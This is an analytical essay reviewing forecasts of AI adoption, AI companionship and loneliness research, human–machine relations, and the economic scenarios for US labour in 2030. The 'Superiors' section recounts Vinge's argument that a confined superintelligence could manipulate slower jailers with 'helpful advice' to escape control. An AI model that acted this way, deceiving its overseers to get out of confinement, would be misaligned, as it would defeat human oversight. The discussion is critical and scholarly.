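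Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Netflix or Facebook. They point out that Netflix charged a subscription and started with a limited catalogue, while social networks are of little use until one's friends join. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They add that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

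### How much people use it

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* surveys US adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In August 2026, 60.8% of them used generative AI. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported 54.6%, after a rise of ten points in twelve months, so growth has slowed. At work, generative AI reached about 44% of people in a third of the time that personal computers took. However, computers were much more expensive to try, and this comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using either.

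The results look different when measured in hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the tracker's results for May, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the earlier figures for hours.

| Measure | Earlier | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people who use generative AI for work | 40.7% (November 2025) | 45.2% | 40.5% |
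| Work hours spent using it | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved, by users' own estimates | 1.6% (2024) | 2.2% | 2.1% |

A saving of 2.1% is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The fall between May and August looks too large to be sampling error in a survey of this size. It might reflect summer holidays, a change in who answered or a real pause, and the next few surveys should help show which.

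So far, AI's capabilities have grown much faster than its use at work. METR's estimates of the length of task that leading models can complete rose roughly fivefold between December 2025 and November 2026, though the later estimates used different tasks. The share of work hours spent using AI rose by only about half between 2024 and May 2026.

Hours of use may become a poor measure, though. Someone who spends two minutes instructing an AI agent that then works all night adds almost nothing to total hours of use. AI Futures Project similarly points out that Amazon changed shopping even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. A better measure for agents would count the finished work that people use.

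Other surveys give different estimates of how many people use AI, partly because their questions differ. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of US employees use it at least weekly, while the tracker's survey found that 39.2% had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, describes an industry association's survey in which 75% of adults had used generative AI and 30% used it daily. A change in wording can also make AI use appear to grow. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some firms that used AI only in accounting or recruitment would then count as users for the first time.

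### Why use differs so much

If capability alone determined use, people doing the same work would use AI about equally. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, tested this by asking workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but adoption exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and in no individual task.

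Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with "exposure scores", which predict where AI is most likely to have a direct effect. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on which score was used. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, possibly because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they work tended to use it more. The scores concern what AI can do, so the remaining variation must have other causes, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

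Differences between countries support the same conclusion. According to the St. Louis Fed, Americans spent 5.2% of work hours using AI in early 2026, roughly double the share in Britain and more than triple the share in Germany, France or Italy. Leading models are available in all of these countries, so better technology is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Many firms have barely started using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that, among businesses surveyed in part of the American Midwest and South, 34% had a small share of employees using AI regularly and another 25% were testing it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborated or how much mental effort their work took. These look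 like the effects of adding a useful tool to an unchanged organisation, as happened with early electric motors.

Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks and that people who take it up at work become more likely to use it at home, which suggests that change could speed up in future. People may need to learn to use AI only once to benefit from it repeatedly. If so, their use could grow quickly even after the number of new users levels off.

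### A belief about history

When the evidence leaves so much open, people rely on their beliefs about how history works. Fisher and Severini argue that these beliefs are mainly what divides "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts but expect growth to level off, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making.

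The belief in acceleration is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's law covers even more, tracing growing order from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through the Singularity to a universe saturated with intelligence. He has called the Singularity our "destiny", but the falling price of computation can't support a claim about the purpose of the universe.

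Sceptics rely on patterns too. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72%, though he called the forecast notional rather than scientific. Fisher and Severini put the present American figure at around 92%, and it is still rising. A forecast that growth will level off is nearly always right eventually, so it is of little use without a date.

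The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling criticized the idea of the Singularity in a 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He called it "an end-of-history notion" that was showing its age, since the world was still intelligible. He said that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks hadn't. He also mocked enthusiasts who thought a smooth line on a graph meant they didn't need to motivate voters or raise funds. That the world was still intelligible in 2004 doesn't count against Vinge, whose range of dates runs to 2030. Sterling's point about water networks is a better objection, and an early version of the diffusion argument. He expected any real singularity to be messy, with several arriving on different schedules, and he thought the people who lived through them would find most things banal.

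Sterling applied the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds" to people who wait passively for the event. The phrase alludes to the Christian belief that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. In both cases, a sudden and irrevocable event, expected soon, offers some believers immortality. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

None of this shows that the forecast is false, because a belief can be true wherever it came from. Johannes Kepler believed that God had arranged the planets according to geometry, and his laws of planetary motion still describe their orbits well. But if people would find a forecast attractive whether or not it was true, their conviction adds little to the evidence. A sceptic's doubt also adds little if the main reason for it is that talk of a transformed world sounds like religion.

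Belief can also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini warn that people who think transformative AI is inevitable have a reason to race for it, which puts pressure on rivals who may not share the belief. Vinge's competition mechanism could then work even if the first mover's advantage were largely imaginary, as long as enough governments and investors believed in it.

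## How are relations between people and machines expected to change?

Relations between people and machines could change well before institutions do, because a lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, while a hospital may need years to change how it works. Writers on the Singularity expect machines to become our companions and eventually our superiors. Some also expect machines to become wards, beings to which people owe care, and others expect people and machines to merge. One machine could fill several of these roles. For example, a companion whose advice people always follow is also, to some degree, a superior.

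### Companions

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that people would have "automated personalities" as teachers, companions and lovers. David Levy, a chess master who also worked on conversational programs, went further in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). He expected people to fall in love with robots and, by about 2050, to marry them. Levy reviewed the reasons psychologists give for people falling in love, such as similarity and knowing that the other person likes them, and argued that engineers could design robots to meet each of these conditions.

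The forecast relies on a simple process. Someone tells an AI companion about a problem when no friend is awake. The program replies at once, in a tone that suits the message. The user feels understood, begins to treat the program as a mind that cares, and confides more the next time. Research supports parts of this account. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work which found that chatbots mirror the emotional tone of a user's messages and tend to echo the user's beliefs. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who turned to their companions more and more after disclosing their troubles and receiving support. Once they were used to a certain kind of affection, a change in the program's behaviour could distress them. A company can make such a change to thousands of companions with one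 software update.

### How many people have an AI companion?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's baseline was that 6% of US adults used AI for companionship at least once a day in July 2025. The median expert expected this share to reach 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that experts expected 10% by 2027, and that the public expected only 20% by 2040. The experts' median forecasts imply that growth will slow from about 18% a year through 2030 to about 7% a year over the following decade.

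Whether these forecasts come true may depend on which poll is used to judge them. The baseline comes from an AP-NORC poll that let respondents decide what "companionship" meant. LEAP's resolution criterion is wider, accepting any credible national poll on daily use of AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort every evening but wouldn't call it a companion might therefore be counted in 2030 but not in 2025.

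Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the exact shares, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks them down by age. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers several countries, reports a much higher figure.

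| Survey | Use | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | Companionship, undefined | 6% daily; 16% ever |
| Pew, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% ever |
| Pew, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% ever; about 20% of those under 30 |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | AI companions | 54.5% of parents; 42.2% of non-parents |

Fewer people told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot for companionship than told AP-NORC that they did so every day. Use for companionship is very unlikely to have fallen that far in seven months while chatbot use was rising, so the wording of the questions or the way the pollsters recruited people must explain much of the gap. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026) describes an Elon University survey with a still broader definition, which includes amusement, role-play and advice on personal matters as well as romantic chat. By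 that definition, nearly 40% of adults under 50 are companion users.

The Elon survey is more useful for showing how attached those users are. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran it, 24% of them would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, and 36% wouldn't miss it at all. Only 11% would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family, and 27% valued the two equally. A minority of people now have the "companions" Kurzweil forecast, but most of that minority would still rather talk to friends or family. Levy's forecast of marriage has much less support.

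### Do companions relieve loneliness?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) examines chatbots as a way of coping with loneliness. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that lonely participants felt less lonely after a brief conversation with a companion chatbot. The effect was comparable to that of talking with a person, while YouTube and video games did little. This makes the forecast of wide use more plausible, because people tend to repeat what makes them feel better. The effects of weeks of daily use remain an open question.

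In a longer trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show that it caused either change. Holidays or the season might have caused both.

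Comparisons between the nine conditions avoid this problem, but the differences were small. People given personal topics ended up a little lonelier but a little less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Another summary of the trial by Fang and colleagues reports no main effects of condition, so recommending a design on this evidence would be unwise.

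The clearest pattern was that people who talked longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. They also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so little contact that few human friendships would show much effect either.

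In a French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 people, split evenly between the two groups. The AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life. They also ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family, although they enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested that talking to an AI may prolong brooding and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend.

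This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness. But researchers told the participants to have these conversations, and people who seek out a companion might respond differently.

Smaller trials found neither benefit nor clear harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 people either chat daily with a companion or play word games for 21 days. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect that would show up in a sample of more than 12,000. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the view that companions are inherently addictive. People who wanted to connect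 tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. New students may be unusually easy to help this way, because a stranger on the same campus can become a real friend. Results might differ for people with fewer chances to meet anyone. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness, although a drop in loneliness within a single group can have other causes.

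Over a longer period, loneliness and the use of chatbots for companionship may each increase the other. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for twelve months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

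The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Osmonbekov, thinks a chatbot can't give people the sense that another person knows them. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Epley disputes the forecast that AI companions will be good for us, which is different from LEAP's forecast. If loneliness drives people to chatbots and chatbots deepen it, their use could keep rising.

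### Superiors

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He expected attempts to confine it to fail, and compared it to a person locked in a house who can communicate only with jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the jailers' time, and could probably devise "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Engineers might instead build strict rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival.

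Eric Drexler disagreed, arguing that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge's thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that people could confine a much faster machine that wants to leave, but it doesn't explain why the machine would want to. The comparison with rabbits has the same gap, because rabbits didn't design people or influence what people want. Vinge himself described as a wonderful dream a "willing slave" a thousand times more capable than its owner, which could grant the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. If such a machine is possible, then superior intelligence alone doesn't stop a machine from being a tool, and his claim depends on the machine's goals.

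Nobody can test the claim directly before strongly superhuman machines exist. A milder forecast, that people will increasingly defer to machines' advice while remaining legally in charge, is easier to check. This can happen without any machine escaping, because people can hand over decisions voluntarily. For example, a patient may always follow a chatbot's advice, or a manager may approve every recommendation without reading it.

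Many people now ask machines for advice. In Pew's February survey, 20% of US adults said they used chatbots to get medical advice, and six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results. Some participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* came to depend on a chatbot's advice after it had supported them repeatedly. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, though this analysis was exploratory.

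However, people can ask a machine for advice without deferring to it, just as they ask friends for advice they have no intention of taking. A direct test would have people make a judgement, show them a machine's answer that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they switch to the wrong answer. Repeating the test every year would show whether deference was growing. The test would also have to separate deference from good sense, because switching to the machine's answer is reasonable if the machine is usually right.

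Gottfried and colleagues found that about two thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and about six in ten lack confidence that US companies will develop it responsibly. But disapproval evidently doesn't stop people from relying on a convenient product. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, and they also stand out for how much they use it. Lack of interest may limit adoption more than distrust does. About half of US adults never use chatbots, and roughly seven in ten of these say they are unlikely to start within a year.

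Users may also struggle to judge whether the advice helps them. Participants in the French trial enjoyed conversations that, on average, left them lonelier. If the same is true of advice about marriages or careers, people could keep trusting a machine whose advice makes their lives worse.

### Wards

In the opposite relation, people have duties to machines. Vinge credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. Under this rule, people would treat lesser machines and animals well, and hope that greater machines would treat people well by the same principle.

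Vinge called it a wonderful and paradoxical idea to treat lesser minds as we would want greater minds to treat us, and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it. Nobody enforces such a rule. The ordinary Golden Rule works partly because the person you help today may help you tomorrow, but a rabbit can't repay a person, and a person may have nothing that a superintelligence needs. A machine might have a selfish reason to be kind if it expected to meet even greater minds that rewarded kindness. Neither condition is certain, and people could follow the rule perfectly and get nothing in return.

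Some of the wards Vinge had in mind would be products of the Singularity. He thought a superhuman world would still have work for minds of roughly human ability, built into devices or serving as components of larger minds. Some might be very human-like, but so single-mindedly dedicated that a person like them would be put in a mental hospital today.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, tried to estimate how many candidates for such concern there will be. He works for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He defines digital minds by traits that an observer can check, without deciding whether the systems feel anything:

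1. goals that stay consistent over time and across situations
2. a stable and distinctive personality
3. the ability to act in a complex environment, physical or digital
4. the ability to learn and grow
5. general intelligence or creativity

A system needs several of these traits but not all of them. Shiller also measures degrees of "mindedness" for some analyses. Each trait scores 1, 2 or 3, and if the total is *n*, mindedness is *n*²/225. A companion that scores 3 each for personality and intelligence, 2 each for goals and learning, and 1 for acting in an environment totals 11, making it 54% minded. Shiller squares the total because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. Oddly, a system that scores 1 on every trait still counts as 11% minded, because its total is 5.

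Shiller's first method estimates demand by going through possible uses, such as virtual friends and secretaries, and guessing how many people will adopt each. His second estimates supply from the growth of AI chips and the share that might run digital minds. Together, the methods suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The 95% confidence interval spans several orders of magnitude, so the true number could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Shiller expects people's comfort with human-like machines to limit the number more than the supply of chips does.

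Most of the digital minds in Shiller's middle estimate are consumer products with personalities, and only a small share are robots. The forecast about wards therefore depends heavily on the forecast about companions, and also on how one counts minds. If one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred users as a hundred virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred minds. That makes sense for measuring social influence, but it is much less suitable for measuring suffering, because there may be one subject, a hundred, or none.

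Kurzweil's 1999 book forecast that when machines claim to be conscious, "we will believe them", according to the publisher's description. A survey could test this without settling whether the machines are conscious. The Elon survey comes close, since 36% of AI companion users agreed at least somewhat that AI cares about their well-being. Some of them may have meant only that it produces caring words, and people can believe that a machine cares about them without caring about it. Stronger evidence would be people making sacrifices for a machine's sake, such as paying to keep an old companion running after they have stopped using it.

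The main objection to judging wards by their appearance is that manufacturers control it. A company can give a chatbot a stable personality because customers like it, or remove one to avoid awkward questions, without changing whether the chatbot can be harmed. Shiller says that today's systems could deserve moral consideration only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some way that isn't obvious. He concentrates on visible traits partly because the public will react to them. He is probably right about that, and users attached to their AI companions might bring about laws to protect them long before philosophers agree on what a companion is.

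### Merger

Vinge called using computers to improve human thought "intelligence amplification". He thought it was an easier route to superhuman minds than AI alone, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. His list of research projects included ways to reach a computer network without sitting at a desk, software to help groups work together, and the internet itself as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

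Much of that list is now part of ordinary life, which is some evidence for amplification in the weak sense. In Pew's survey, 30% of US adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. But amplification in the strong sense requires users who "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", and Vinge gave no rule for deciding when users meet that description. One reasonable test is whether a person with an AI does better than the same AI alone. If the person adds nothing, the machine has replaced human intelligence rather than amplified it. The order of events also looks different from the one Vinge favoured. Capable AI agents have come first, while direct brain connections are still medical devices for a small number of patients.

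Vinge wrote that a link between brain and computer carrying only 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. It might not require surgeons to choose the exact neurons, since the brain can learn to use the signals it receives. A connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a huge number of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed understanding of vision. Adding a channel like that to the ones the brain already has would be far harder. Vinge suggested growing the connections as the brain develops, starting with animal embryos.

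Brain implants have so far followed the modest part of this plan, letting some paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford described an implant that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute for a woman who could no longer speak clearly. If English carries about one bit of information per letter, that is roughly six bits per second. This is far slower than the link Vinge had in mind, but it can still transform a patient's life. Such a device restores an ability most people have and doesn't raise anyone's intelligence.

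Kurzweil's link between brain and cloud would require tiny robots that can travel through the capillaries, exchange signals with huge numbers of neurons and remain safe for years. Today's electrodes, which surgeons place in or on the brain, are weak evidence that robots could do any of this. His 1999 forecast of information fed "straight into our brains along direct neural pathways" is too vague to be a useful test, because cochlear implants were already sending sound signals to the auditory nerves of deaf people when he made it.

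Demand is also a problem, because healthy people already have a fast channel into the brain through their eyes and can reach an AI by talking to a phone. An implant would have to improve on these enough to justify surgery, unless Kurzweil's robots made surgery unnecessary. The implants that patients accept now are easier to justify because people who can't speak or move have much worse alternatives.

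### Which relations have begun?

Companionship has the best early evidence. Millions of people use AI for it, some are attached to it, and pollsters can check LEAP's 2027 forecast within about a year if they agree on a definition. The evidence for deference is weaker. People clearly seek machines' advice, but the surveys don't measure how often they follow it against their own judgement. Some users believe that AI cares about them, which may be a first step towards treating machines as wards, though it isn't yet a sense of duty. Amplification through screens and phones is common. There is no early evidence of a machine that has stopped being anyone's tool, or of a human mind that runs partly in the cloud.

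## How are work and income expected to change?

In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite. This forecast leaves open what would happen to people's incomes. Someone without a job might be destitute, or might live comfortably on dividends or government payments.

Amadori and colleagues describe the replacement doctrine, a broad family of views in which AI takes over human tasks but the economy remains recognisable. Some proponents expect only partial automation, while others expect people to take part in the economy only by owning capital and buying things. At that extreme, what people can afford depends on what they own or what others give them.

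The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, shows how far an economy has moved in that direction. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. A falling labour share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. If it falls from 60% to 50% while national income doubles, workers as a group earn two thirds more.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

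Economists usually study automation task by task, because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a nurse who still has a job but does a different mix of tasks. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation, or chart a patient's vital signs by itself, which is automation. It also creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

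Automation both lowers and raises demand for workers. It moves the pay for a task from a worker to the owner of a machine. But it makes the finished product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which creates more work for the people who do the remaining tasks. Higher output also raises demand for work that machines can't do. For instance, if architects and planners finish their designs sooner, builders may get more projects.

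The effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on how much demand rises. Suppose AI lets a lawyer review contracts twice as fast, halving the cost of each review. If clients then ordered twice as many reviews, the firm would need as many lawyers as before. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that demand rises less than that. Under its assumption, clients would order about 41% more reviews, and lawyers would spend about 29% fewer hours on them.

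Tasks that machines can't do also limit the total gain. If machines did half of all tasks (measured by cost) for free, and every product needed tasks in fixed proportions, output could at most double, because people would have only twice as much time for the other half. Korinek and colleagues assume that businesses can partly substitute one task for another, which raises the limit to four times the original output. The remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, and the people who do them can often charge more.

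### Three scenarios for 2030

In a paper for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues apply this model to the US economy at the start of 2030. They count management, professional, sales and office work as cognitive occupations, which employ about 62% of workers. They assume that AI has no direct effect on tasks in any other occupation.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
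|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work that involves AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 that AI takes over | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

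The 14% share for mid-2026 comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The 10% share for the same date is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that use AI apply it to only a few of their tasks. They assumed the values for 2030 and did not assign probabilities to them.

AI's effect on productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, is approximately labour's starting share of income multiplied by the share of tasks that AI affects, how often people use it and the gain each time. The gain is expressed as a logarithm, so 0.80 means that a task becomes about 2.2 times as productive. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14%, compared with 13.4% from the exact solution. GDP rises by much more because AI makes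 capital more profitable, which attracts investment.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
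| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the substantial scenario would be unusual. Its growth rate is higher than the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, and its labour share falls almost as much in four years as the actual labour share fell in the four decades after 1980. The extreme scenario has no precedent. It also requires the share of work that involves AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. That would be much faster than the recent pace of adoption, even allowing for work that agents do alone, which surveys of working hours miss.

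Unemployment rises in the model because people who lose cognitive jobs struggle to change occupation. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work in the other group of occupations is about 17% as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own, and in the extreme scenario it is only 4% as effective. The paper bases the 17% on past moves between occupations, but no past episode shows what would happen if a large part of the office workforce searched at once.

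The unemployment forecast also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages fell immediately to the level at which employers would hire everyone available, they would end up 42% below the no-AI path, and 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8% above that path, and 24% would be unemployed. Low unemployment in 2030 would therefore not rule out harm to cognitive workers, because their wages could have fallen instead.

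Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults about the model's main inputs, such as what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how widely people will use it. With the typical respondent's answers, the model produces roughly the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. Answers varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

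### Who receives the gain?

In the extreme scenario, US GDP at the start of 2030 is about $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts it at $33.56 trillion without AI. The labour shares in the table can be used to divide GDP into labour and capital income.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $33.6 trillion | $44.4 trillion | +$10.9 trillion |
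| Workers' income | 60% = $20.1 trillion | 45.2% = $20.1 trillion | about zero |
| Capital owners' income | 40% = $13.4 trillion | 54.8% = $24.4 trillion | +$10.9 trillion |

The economy grows by a third, and capital owners receive nearly the whole gain. Workers' income stays level because their share of GDP falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third (¾ × 4/3 = 1). This balance is a coincidence of the chosen inputs. The forecast that workers will gain nothing is much less secure than the forecast that GDP will rise, because it depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as chips, data centres and power stations. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI and the labour share would be 49.1%, so workers' income would be about 17% higher. If capital were much scarcer than the paper assumes, workers' income would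 be about 17% lower.

The total also obscures a large shift in pay between workers. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount. The government could make up the loss with a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, the main US pension and health programmes for older people. Korinek and colleagues point out that such compensation mostly doesn't happen on its own, as was the case in the regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports.

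Less impressive machines could leave workers worse off. In one variant of the substantial scenario, AI does 90% of its work alone and creates no new human tasks, while capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, but workers lose income equal to 4.3% of GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. Economists call this "so-so automation". When a machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker, the worker still loses the entire wage for the task, but the gain in output is too small to raise wages much elsewhere.

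Sources also differ on the starting labour share. Korinek and colleagues use 60% as the conventional value for the United States, but Brown reports a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, probably because the two figures define labour income differently. Anyone who mixed them up would conclude that the labour share had already fallen further than forecast for 2030 in the substantial scenario.

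### Vinge's elite and the missing robots

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5% between mid-2026 and 2030, and many of the people who leave move into physical and personal work, where wages rise by a third. This outcome would match Vinge's prediction about high-level jobs, but not his expectation that a small intellectual elite would be the ones who keep working, because the workers in greatest demand would include electricians and builders.

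This result assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If capable robots became cheap soon afterwards, displaced office workers could lose their new jobs too. The boundary between the two groups is also rough. The paper counts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, as cognitive workers, yet Anthropic names nursing as a job displaced programmers might move into.

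The model also doesn't produce an intelligence explosion. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas become harder to find. Any self-improvement by AI is part of the model's assumed inputs, so the model can't show whether Good's loop would start. Korinek and colleagues think they probably underestimate AI's effect on innovation, and at least two of the economists who reviewed a draft agreed. Other reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

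### Why the low estimates are so low

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, and OECD economists have produced estimates of the same order of magnitude. Scenarios by Korinek reach GDP growth of 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

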